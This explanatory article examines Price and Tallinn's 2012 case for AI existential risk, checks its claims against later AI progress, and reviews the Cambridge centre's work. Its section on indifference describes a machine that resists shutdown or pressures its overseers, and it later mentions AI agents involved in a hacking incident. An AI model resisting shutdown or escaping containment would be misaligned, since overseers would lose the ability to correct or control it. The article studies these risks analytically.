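# Price and Tallinn's 2012 case for studying AI risk at Cambridge, and how it held up

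## How the centre came about and what the 2012 article argued

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a University of Cambridge centre for research on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Its founders are the philosopher Huw Price, the software engineer Jaan Tallinn, who helped create the internet phone service Skype, and the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. In August 2012, when the centre was still little more than a website, Price and Tallinn published *Artificial intelligence – can we keep it in the box?* in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. They argued that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day endanger humanity and that the danger deserved serious research. A note at the end announced the new centre.

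### From a taxi to a proposal

At the end of August 2011, Tallinn spoke in Copenhagen at a conference of FQXi, an institute for foundational questions in physics. He said that people would soon build an AI superior to themselves, and that he feared it would wipe them out. One listener described the talk the next day in a blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), but was unconvinced. The blogger thought that a really intelligent species would understand that life is precious.

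Price was at the conference too, and shared a taxi with Tallinn on the way to the dinner. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) reports that Price asked what Tallinn did these days, and Tallinn answered that he spent much of his time trying to get people to pay attention to the risk from AI. Price described the ride in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a January 2013 essay for the New York Times. He wrote that Tallinn thought his chance of dying in an AI accident was as high as his chance of dying of heart disease or cancer. Price had heard that AI might be dangerous, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone from the software business.

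Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, and he already knew Rees, who had warned for years about ways technology might threaten human survival. Price thought he could help bring Rees and Tallinn together. He and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at Cambridge. According to Hebden, the three agreed to set up the centre when they met there.

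Tallinn gave the lecture on 1 February 2012. Loveless (2012), in *The Intelligence Stairway*, reported its main idea, a staircase on which each force that shapes the Earth's future creates the one that replaces it. Evolution produced humans, human technology is taking over from evolution, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, could take over from humans. Tallinn presented the same model in Sydney in July. CSER's *The Intelligence Stairway* (2012) announced that talk, and the August article recommends it to readers.

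The website had gone up in June. The founders first called it the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, and their early list of advisers included Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on existential risk. Bostrom told io9, a science and science-fiction site, that the project might raise humanity's total effort on securing its long-term future by perhaps a fifth, which suggests how small that effort was. The university announced the proposed centre on 25 November 2012. Hui (2012) reported in an Associated Press article, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, that the launch was planned for 2013. The first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*.

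### Three founders, three views of AI

Tallinn was the most alarmed. Loveless reports that in the Cambridge lecture Tallinn called ecological catastrophe almost inevitable once a machine takes control of its own destiny. He thought AGI would most likely arrive by accident, from a bug in a program, and cited an estimate that some 300 people might already be able to create it. But his mood varied. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Price said Tallinn made the comparison with cancer and heart disease in his "pessimistic moments".

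Price wrote in his 2013 essay that he had not yet seen a strong case for that much pessimism, though he disclaimed any great expertise. His own case for concern was more general and rested on three propositions. The first is that human intelligence is contingent, because evolution produced it under tight limits, including energy, time, materials and the width of the birth canal. The second is that it is essential to us, because it explains our success as a species and has stayed roughly constant for thousands of years. The third is that we will probably use technology to get round the biological limits, either by altering our minds or by building machines of comparable ability. If all three hold, the most important constant in human life will start to change. Price saw no compelling grounds for confidence that we would come through in reasonable shape, and he thought this was reason enough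 to worry, though he did not infer that disaster would follow.

Rees worried mainly about risks other than AI, and Price noted that biotechnology gets the most attention in his work. He had also been openly sceptical of the "singularity", the idea that machine intelligence will at some point become runaway. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) recalls that in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* he placed the idea's best-known proponents "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared their belief to the Christian expectation of the Rapture. He had not changed his mind much by the time he co-founded the centre. In the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, he sided with those who do not expect a singularity by mid-century, though he did expect machines of superhuman intellect "within a few centuries". When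 an interviewer for WNYC Studios, an American radio producer, asked him for his lowest-probability existential risk, he said, "I hope the runaway computer catastrophe is no probability, but I don't know." He told io9 that he still put the odds of a serious setback to civilisation this century at about even, but he declined to name one technology as the worst threat.

The founders also differed about the institution. At an anniversary panel that CSER (2021) wrote up, Tallinn recalled that one founder wanted strong links to the British government, another to raise the topic's profile worldwide, and another in-depth academic research.

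### The argument in six steps

The article takes up two older ideas. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Burden and colleagues quote this condition, but Price and Tallinn leave it out.

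The second idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In a 1993 lecture quoted in the magazine Maisonneuve (2010), Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of "the human era" shortly after. He popularised the word "singularity" for that point, though John von Neumann had used it in the 1950s. Vinge's answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as people was "Yes, but only briefly", which Price and Tallinn quote at the start of their article.

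The boxes in the article are human skulls, which hold the only human-level intelligence known so far, and suspicious parcels. The article never discusses whether people could keep a powerful AI locked inside a sealed system, though the title suggests this subject. Price and Tallinn attribute much of the case to unnamed "pessimists", who answer unnamed optimists, and they write "we think" only when they reach the question of what to do.

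1. Human-level intelligence is physically possible, because brains have it. Doubters point to the "AI winters", periods when money and interest dried up after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. Price and Tallinn reply that people once doubted heavier-than-air flight too, although birds had been flying all along. Nature has fitted human intelligence into a skull, so anyone who holds that technology can never match it owes a reason. In his 2013 essay Price turned this into a challenge. How far could machines climb: to the level of a fish, or an early mammal? Wherever the doubter draws the line, he asks what biology did next that no machine could do. He granted that the brain might already be as good as intelligence gets, or that working out how it does its tricks might be beyond us.

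2. Hardware and software are both moving towards that level. For hardware the evidence is Moore's law, the observation that the computing power of a chip doubles about every two years, which makes a factor of 32 in a decade. For software it is the advance of "narrow AI", meaning AI that handles particular tasks. Price and Tallinn list chess, trivia games, flying, driving, financial trading, and the recognition of faces, speech and handwriting as fields where machines had already beaten people. They picture the human brain as a horizontal line and the machines as a steeply rising curve, and conclude that the two "seem destined to intersect".

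3. Machines that program better than people would speed up technology itself. Most of the successes on that list looked harmless in 2012, apart from some bruised grandmasters and a few glitches on financial markets. But some fields matter more than others. Driverless cars might remake economies in a decade or so, and programming matters more still, since a machine that excels at it can help to write its successor. This is where Good's explosion comes in. Once computers overtake human programmers, progress no longer has to wait for people to think and talk to one another; it moves at the speed of silicon, and the future becomes radically unpredictable.

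4. Such machines would by default be indifferent to us. We value love, happiness and survival because of our evolutionary history, which we share with other animals and not with computer programs. So there is no reason to expect an AI to share those values. For the same reason there is none to expect hatred, since hostility is an animal emotion too. The trouble is that indifference can be enough. Gorillas are dying out mostly because humans control their environment and run it for other purposes, and hardly at all because humans wish them harm. Price told the Associated Press that the danger lay in "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". His 2013 essay has a homelier example, an automated furniture factory that finds it can raise output by seizing resources on which people depend. Nobody needs to settle whether the factory can think, he argued, because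 what counts is how well it controls its surroundings. Researchers now discuss this under the name of alignment: making an AI system act as the people responsible for it intend. Price and Tallinn do not use the word.

5. Nobody knows the date, but some trends point to the middle of this century. Price and Tallinn admit that they cannot measure the gap between the line and the curve, because no one yet knows exactly what separates human thought from the learning algorithms of the day. Their one dated forecast comes from a study by Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg of whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this might be feasible around mid-century. When Price spoke for himself that November he was looser, and said "this or the next century".

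6. Even a small chance of disaster justifies caution. Police send an expensive robot to inspect a suspicious package although they know that very few such packages are bombs. An intelligence explosion could be the last bomb humanity ever meets, so suspicion would make sense even if we had good reason to think the risk very small. And we lack even that reassurance, Price and Tallinn add, because nobody knows enough to estimate the risk with much confidence.

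The sixth step does not depend on agreement about the odds, which may be why three people who disagreed about them could found a centre together. Tallinn told his Cambridge audience that the probability was above zero and therefore worth attention. He liked to compare precautions to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even though seat belts occasionally do harm. Rees compared them to insuring a house that one does not expect to burn down. Price returned to the principle a decade later in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) and gave it a slogan.

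### What Price and Tallinn asked for

The article ends with two requests, the first of which is to stop treating intelligent machines as science fiction and to think of them as something that we or our descendants may face. Price said in the university's announcement that this mattered to him because, if the risks are real, it is a further danger that they sound too far-fetched for serious investigation. News coverage did not help much. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator, and *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, collected similar headlines, including one about a "Terminator centre" opening at Cambridge.

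The second request is for research into how people can hand over intellectual work to machines safely and to their own benefit. Price and Tallinn's best reason for hope was that, unlike a parcel bomb, which arrives finished, the future of AI was still being assembled by hundreds of developers and scientists, so there might be time to make it safer. They did not propose a method or a law, though in February Tallinn had told his Cambridge audience that he hoped for a policy to regulate against accidents with AGI.

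The centre they announced was to work on more than AI. In the article's closing note, they describe its task as research to "identify and mitigate catastrophic risk from developments in human technology, including AI". The university's list in November included biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence". Hebden attributes this breadth to Rees's influence, and mentions synthetic biology and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) among the early topics.

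Price wrote in 2013 that by "existential risks" the founders meant, roughly, catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault" because they come from human technology. The usual definition is wider. The website *Existential Risk* counts anything that threatens to extinguish intelligent life from Earth, or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically, whatever the cause, so an asteroid could qualify. The founders left out asteroids and volcanoes on purpose, because scientists had already studied them comparatively well and the danger from them was arguably minor next to what people might do to themselves.

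## The article's claims about AI, checked against events

The first five steps of the argument in The Conversation are claims about AI, and there is now enough evidence to judge most of them. The sixth is a rule for acting under uncertainty, so events cannot confirm or refute it.

### Whether machines can reach the human level

The argument's first step, that machines can in principle reach the human level, came with no date or method. There has been no AI winter since 2012, though doubters had pointed to the earlier ones. *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, last updated in November 2026, also shows no slowdown. The best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning models" appeared. These models go through a problem step by step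 before answering. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year.

Price had asked doubters whether machines would stall at the level of a fish or of an early mammal. Machine abilities have not developed in the order that animal abilities evolved. Machines can do mathematics that defeats nearly everyone, but engineers have worked for well over a decade on automating driving, which most adults learn in a few months. No machine yet does everything that people can do, so this step in the argument is not yet fully proven. It still looks right, and anyone who expects a permanent ceiling has to explain why there is no sign of one.

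### Faster hardware and the caravan of narrow AI

The hardware half of the second step rested on Moore's law. Training computation, the total arithmetic used to train a model, has been a better guide to AI progress. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that it doubled about every 20 months until 2010, in line with Moore's law, and faster after that. Burden and colleagues reprint a chart from that work, with a caption that gives doubling times of about two years before 2010, 5.7 months from then until around 2015, and 9.9 months after that. Their text gives 3.4 months for the whole period since 2012, which does not fit the chart. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, or grown about fivefold a year.

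Most of that growth comes from higher spending. The performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year, roughly the pace the article expected. But the cost of training a leading model has also grown 3.5-fold each year, and together these increase training computation a little over fivefold a year (3.5 × 1.49). The training computation of the top models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, while Moore's law would give a factor of eight over six years.

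So the article was right about hardware, but for a different reason than the one it gave. The hardware trend depends on spending, so it will last only as long as somebody pays for it. The Next Web reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, admitted that today's revenue cannot justify the spending and warned of a possible "air pocket". That would look much like an AI winter, but it would reflect limits on funding and provide little evidence about the limits of machines.

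Price and Tallinn expected the "caravan" of narrow AI software to take over one domain after another. They did not mention neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain that learn from examples. Neural networks were decades old, but by 2012, the year of the article, hardware had become good enough, partly thanks to Moore's law, for researchers to build them large and deep, and progress accelerated. Price and Tallinn's description remained fairly accurate for several years. Burden and colleagues list Atari games, the board game Go, the video game Dota 2 and a breakthrough in predicting how proteins fold, each the work of a separate system.

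Language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, broke the pattern. Developers used to train each model for a single task, such as translation or judging whether a review was positive, and it did badly at anything else. Larger models trained on more text proved surprisingly general, so one system moved into many domains at once. The article was wrong about how AI would spread across domains. It also left out machines that learn from what people have written, which were the most important kind to consider in the later steps of its argument.

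The article also overstated what computers could do in 2012. It listed driving among the fields humans had already lost to computers, and the decade or so that Price and Tallinn gave driverless cars to transform economies has passed. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo has needed more than 15 years and 200 million driverless miles to get where it is, and that its head of onboard software thinks better AI alone will not make driverless cars safe to deploy at scale.

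### Software that writes software

Most of the article's alarm comes from its third step, in which progress changes speed at "the moment computers become better programmers than humans". AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so if programming ability triggers that change, it should have happened by now.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of a new model, reports no significant "end-to-end" acceleration of AI research and development as of October at Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the Gemini models. It also reports that AI is taking over some components of the work while people remain involved. The absence of "end-to-end" acceleration does not rule out large gains in single parts of the process.

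On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This conflicts with the October finding less than it seems to, because the newspaper explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors, while Good had in mind machines that do the designing. The term also has commercial value. Sekhon called it "a key component of the AI investment thesis". The October finding comes from a detailed safety assessment and probably deserves more weight, though the laboratory has released newer models since.

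METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best evidence of a real speed-up. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, spent eleven weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and they guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it. They saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

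These numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it.

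A rival explanation is the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI found that progress has sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of them. They can hardly be the full explanation at Anthropic, because the first ones came out in September 2024 and METR's comparison period already includes a year of them. But that period also includes six months without them, and those slower months may make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

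Even a doubling is far less than the growth in code. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how much an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would increase research output. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, raises the growth in code to the power of that share. Research output therefore grows by a factor of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. METR also tried other formulas, which all gave more than a doubling.

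Progress also depends on more than a researcher's output. Experiments take chips and time, however quickly someone writes the code. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it made them faster. The tools have improved enormously since, but the result is a reason to trust measurements over what staff report.

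All this counts against programming as the turning point. AI research also involves choosing what to try, securing computing power and judging the results, and when machines take over the coding, the pace depends more on those other jobs. Good's own version holds up better than the article's, because his ultraintelligent machine beats people at every intellectual activity. Price and Tallinn lowered the threshold to programming alone, which machines have largely taken over without any one moment at which progress changed speed.

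Whether the explosion will come later is undecided. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an evaluation for Epoch AI, Owen concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D. But The Algorithmic Bridge reports in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* that one OpenAI model "autonomously" carried out the later training of a sibling model, though people still have to supervise much of the process. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's findings as a sign that full self-improvement may be less than a year off, though he calls this a naive extrapolation.

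Researchers at Google DeepMind expect something more gradual. *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, a summary of their June 2026 paper on what follows human-level AI, describes a cascade of breakthroughs rather than one explosive leap, with the caveat that runaway acceleration "cannot be ruled out". The paper also considers a route to superintelligence that, unlike Good's, doesn't require each machine to design a better one, only that somebody pay for more chips. According to the Chinese article *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (新智元, 2026), if a thousand copies of a human-level AI multiplied tenfold each year as computing power grew, there would be a hundred million after five years, and together they would count as a superintelligence.

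### Indifference

In the fourth step, Price and Tallinn predicted indifference, and they used the example of gorillas to show how indifference can do harm through competition for resources. Burden and colleagues give a more general reason to expect such competition, which they trace to the researchers Bostrom and Omohundro. Whatever a system's goal is, more resources and freedom from interference will usually help the system achieve it.

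Freedom from interference includes not being switched off, and designers cannot easily remove that incentive. Burden and colleagues describe work by Soares and others on a machine with a shut-down button. If the machine values shutting down less than carrying on, it will resist. If it values shutting down more, it will try to make its overseers press the button. If the designers balance the two exactly, the machine has a reason to take large risks and to force a shut-down in all but the best outcomes. The argument assumes that the machine always acts to get the highest score on some measure. Burden and colleagues point out that people do not obviously behave this way, so an intelligent machine may not have to either.

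Language models complicate the article's argument from evolution. They have no evolutionary history, but they learn from human writing, which contains a lot about what people value. However, that knowledge may not govern what a model does. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", as Burden and colleagues explain it, holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If he is right, a machine could understand what people care about and still not care about it. The outcome would be the one the article warned of, but the remedy would be different. Developers would need to focus less on teaching a machine what people value than on making that knowledge guide its actions.

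At least one real case now makes the fourth step less hypothetical. METR investigated how AI agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident also bears on the question in the article's title, whether AI can be kept in a box, because agents that take part in hacking are hardly contained. It does not by itself show that machines have lasting aims of their own, and it falls far short of the loss of control over the planet that concerned Price and Tallinn. The fourth step is undecided, and its argument from evolution looks weaker than it did in 2012.

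### The middle of the century

The fifth step is the only one with a date, which Price and Tallinn took from Sandberg and Bostrom's study of whole brain emulation. Emulation still has far to go. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) presents a complete map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has some 86 billion, and a map is not yet a working copy. The AI developed since the article appeared did not come from scanning brains, so the article's date rests on a technology that has so far played no part in AI's progress.

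Whether the date proves too late, too early or roughly right depends on what counts as human-level. Some people in the industry think we have already passed that threshold. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and his rival Elon Musk both say we are already in the singularity. Both have companies to promote, and a singularity in Vinge's sense should be more obvious than the changes so far.

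Forecasting records are better evidence, and some recent forecasts have been too slow. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He also places METR's result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. He quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. Older forecasts were sometimes too early, though. Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023. Errors over a year or two are weak evidence about a forecast that spans nearly forty years, but they suggest that the article's date is more likely to be too late than too early. According to *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?*, Tallinn spoke in Copenhagen of the "near future", which may prove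 the better guess.

It is therefore too early to tell whether the predicted date is right, but the reasoning behind it was wrong. If the date proves too late, the error would not help the optimists, because it would leave less time for the research Price and Tallinn wanted.

### What the article left out

The article mentions hundreds of AI developers but doesn't discuss competition among them. Its comparison with a suspicious package also leaves out competition, because police can take their time over a package when no one else is hurrying to open it first.

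In 2026 the rivalry is obvious. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Meanwhile, his company was improving its models at the pace METR measured. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes an OpenAI employee who would probably press a "magic button" for a global slowdown if one could be coordinated. The article's main purpose was to persuade people that the danger is real. These people already believe that, but they need some assurance that others will stop too, which research into safe machines does not provide.

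Governments compete as well. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) reports that the American vice president, JD Vance, told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". European leaders expressed similar views, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the same audience that the biggest risk could be missing out. Price and Tallinn had worried that people would dismiss the risk from AI as science fiction, but had not considered that people might take the technology seriously and hurry to develop it for that reason.

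The article's other omission is misuse, meaning harm by people who use AI as a tool. Every danger it describes comes from the machines themselves. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon covers misuse for about forty pages, including weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, before it turns to loss of control. A developer can put safeguards on a model that it runs on its own computers, but it has little control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model only six to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber abilities. Solving the problem of indifference would not prevent misuse, since a machine that faithfully does what its user wants would do so for a criminal too.

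## What the centre did about AI

The centre produced little research of its own in its first years. It worked mainly on the first request in Price and Tallinn's 2012 article, that people stop treating intelligent machines as science fiction, by bringing people together and raising money. Its best-known publication on AI, in 2018, was about misuse, a danger the article had left out.

### A conference and a new institute

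In January 2015, AI researchers from universities and companies met in Puerto Rico with people worried about where the technology was heading. Thousands of people later signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Its central demand, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", is close to Price and Tallinn's second request, for safety research. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was on the centre's advisory panel.

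CSER lists the conference among its achievements and says that it "helped organise" the event. But a CSER progress report from spring 2019 names only the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, as the organiser. The two accounts are compatible, since Tallinn co-founded that institute as well. But CSER's first postdoctoral researchers did not start until eight months after the conference, so the centre's part was probably small. The conference had large effects. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* reports that Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million that year, which it used for grants to AI safety researchers.

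The centre can claim much more credit for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), an AI institute that it launched at Cambridge in 2016. The Leverhulme Trust, a charity that funds research, provided £10 million over ten years, whereas Tallinn had started CSER with close to $200,000, according to Popular Science. Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley joined CFI as partners, but the initiative came from Cambridge, and probably no one else there would have asked for the money. The grant ends in 2026, and CFI still has staff and its own master's course.

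The centre also continued to hold meetings. In January 2019 its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and colleagues ran a workshop on AI safety at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the largest conferences in the field. Researchers presented more than 20 papers at the workshop. CSER believes such workshops encourage leading AI researchers to publish on safety, which is plausible, though some of those papers would surely have appeared elsewhere. By that January, Shahar Avin, another researcher at the centre, had run over a dozen role-playing exercises about the future of AI, some with staff of leading AI laboratories.

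### Research on misuse and on racing

Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018, after a workshop that the centre held with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They asked how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI over the next five years or so, and sorted the threats into those against computers, physical safety and politics. AI could make existing attacks cheaper, for example by writing a tailored fraudulent email to each of a million people. It could also make new attacks possible, such as turning a swarm of drones on a crowd.

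The 2012 article is about machines that are indifferent to what happens to us, whereas the 2018 report is about people using obedient machines to do harm. Misuse was also easier to study at the time. Experts on fraud or drones could usefully assess what the AI of 2018 would add to problems they already knew, but nobody had yet seen a machine escape human control.

In a case study called *Existential Risk*, Cambridge reports that a House of Lords committee and a partnership led by American security agencies cited the report, though the evidence for each is a single footnote.

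Competition was another subject missing from the 2012 article. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave, now CFI's academic director, distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can make people hurry and treat each other as enemies even if nobody is racing yet. A real race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and may make conflict more likely. The winner of a race might also gain great power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh urged researchers to describe AI as something to develop together.

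Their analysis has held up well, but few people with power took the advice. Companies and governments now speak openly of a race. Gentler language might have made little difference, given how much money and military advantage were at stake.

### Did OpenAI follow the centre's recommendation?

Cambridge wrote its case study for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the assessment that helps decide how much public research money each British university gets. Effects outside academia counted for a quarter of the score, so universities had good reason to describe theirs favourably.

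The boldest claim about AI in *Existential Risk* concerns OpenAI. Brundage, Avin and colleagues had recommended taking more care in publishing AI research and, in some cases, assessing the risks beforehand. Cambridge writes that OpenAI started to follow this norm and in early 2019 delayed publishing some results "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". Cambridge claims this started a wide debate and changed behaviour across the AI community.

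On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and declined to release the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". But it published the research itself the same day, in a paper on its results, together with a small version of the model.

The recommendation can also hardly be called the centre's, since only four of the 26 people who wrote the 2018 report worked there. Two of the others, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI, and Brundage joined the company later in 2018. All three were named on the GPT-2 announcement, so people who had recommended caution helped to practise it a year after the report. The report may have influenced OpenAI through them, but OpenAI's staff may equally have brought the idea to the report.

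OpenAI traced its decision to a different source. Its announcement quoted the company's April 2018 charter, in which OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it publishes. The report came out two months before the charter and may have influenced it, but this is a guess.

Cambridge supports the claim with a testimonial from a programme lead at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits. OpenAI and CFI were both members, and the centre's researchers later worked with the Partnership on a report about publication norms. A statement from OpenAI would have been far more convincing.

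OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full version in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It published a paper on GPT-3 in 2020 but let outsiders use the model only through its own servers. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept even the model's size secret, citing competition as well as safety. A company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason not to give it away, so this later secrecy is poor evidence of caution. OpenAI has since released some open-weight models.

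The advice to assess risks before publication has held up better. Leading developers now routinely publish a safety report with a new model, as Google did for Gemini 4 Argon. The 2018 report probably helped make such caution respectable, and the centre deserves some of the credit. But there is no good evidence that OpenAI held back GPT-2 because the centre had recommended it.

### Advice to governments

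The centre's claims about policy have similar problems. Cambridge's *Existential Risk* says the centre had a "significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper on AI, through two written submissions and long discussions with the Commission's expert group. Its evidence is a copy of the advice, which proves that the centre sent it but not that anyone used it. CSER also reports that Avin and his colleague Haydn Belfield commented on a draft of the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, again drawing on the report about misuse. It says this "helped influence" the final guidelines, but doesn't name a passage that changed.

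The evidence from the United Nations is somewhat better, because it shows that somebody outside the centre valued its researchers' work. Researchers from the centre and the Future of Humanity Institute advised a UN panel on digital cooperation about how the world might govern AI. The panel received more than 150 submissions and picked theirs as one of five to feature at an online meeting.

The centre's researchers sent evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry into extreme risks. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues argued for asking the same three questions about any threat instead of going through hazards one by one. The questions were which vital system the threat could break, how the damage could spread around the world, and why people might fail to stop it. A dangerous new disease, for example, attacks the human body, spreads through transport networks and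 becomes a catastrophe if nobody contains it in time.

This evidence mentions AI several times, as one risk among many. Avin and colleagues wanted Britain to take an early lead on arms control for military AI, especially where it involves nuclear weapons, and to fund regulation and auditing that could hold developers to account. They did not mention the possibility of a machine with its own aims.

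The centre's best-documented success in Parliament was a cross-party group on the interests of future generations. The group held five events on managing technological risks, and its coordinator testified that it would not exist without the centre's research. Even so, accounts differ on who founded it. According to the case study, the centre's researchers created the group with politicians, but according to the 2019 progress report, Cambridge students set it up and the researchers mentored them.

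### How much of the work was about AI

Two of the centre's progress reports list its publications, which makes a rough count possible. CSER lists 11 in the report from spring 2019, and CSER lists 12 in the one for October 2019 to January 2020. Sorted by main subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Spring 2019 | Oct 2019 to Jan 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Existential or catastrophic risk in general | 3 | 5 | 8 |
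| Ethics | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Climate and fossil fuels | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Past disasters and collapses | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 11 | 12 | 23 |

AI accounts for just over a fifth of the list, or about a quarter counting a paper on how companies use personal data to influence people. Only one of the five AI publications is technical, a survey of which features of an AI system matter for its safety, such as whether people can interrupt it. The other four cover the split between near-term and long-term worries about AI, ways of exploring AI futures, norms for publishing research, and the meaning of "transformative AI". None of the five offers a method for alignment.

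These numbers are small and cover less than a year of work, and a book counts the same as an editorial. The centre's advice to governments focused more on AI, which was the subject of two of the three formal submissions in the spring 2019 report. Its conferences may have focused less on it. CSER's (2022) programme for its conference that April includes a panel on forecasting the risks from AI, but only three of the 24 short talks are clearly about AI. Another three are about volcanoes, a hazard that the founders had originally set aside.

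Technical alignment work therefore happened mostly elsewhere, and Tallinn paid for some of it. By 2018 he was donating to 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, hoping that one would work. Popular Science reports that he had given more than $600,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and more than $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Stuart Armstrong studied off switches and ways of confining a powerful AI. The centre was one of several efforts Tallinn backed, and it never had to do everything that the article asked for.

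When Popular Science interviewed Tallinn at a conference in Cambridge, the centre had about 20 researchers, who studied climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons as well as AI. "Those are really just gateway drugs," he said of the other topics. He hoped that people who came because of a familiar threat would stay because of superintelligent machines. Over dinner he told another guest that he was not interested in near-term risks.

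CSER also defends its breadth by arguing that the major risks are too entangled to study in isolation, and that they raise the same difficulties, such as how to investigate very unlikely events that have never happened. What researchers learn about one risk can then help with the others.

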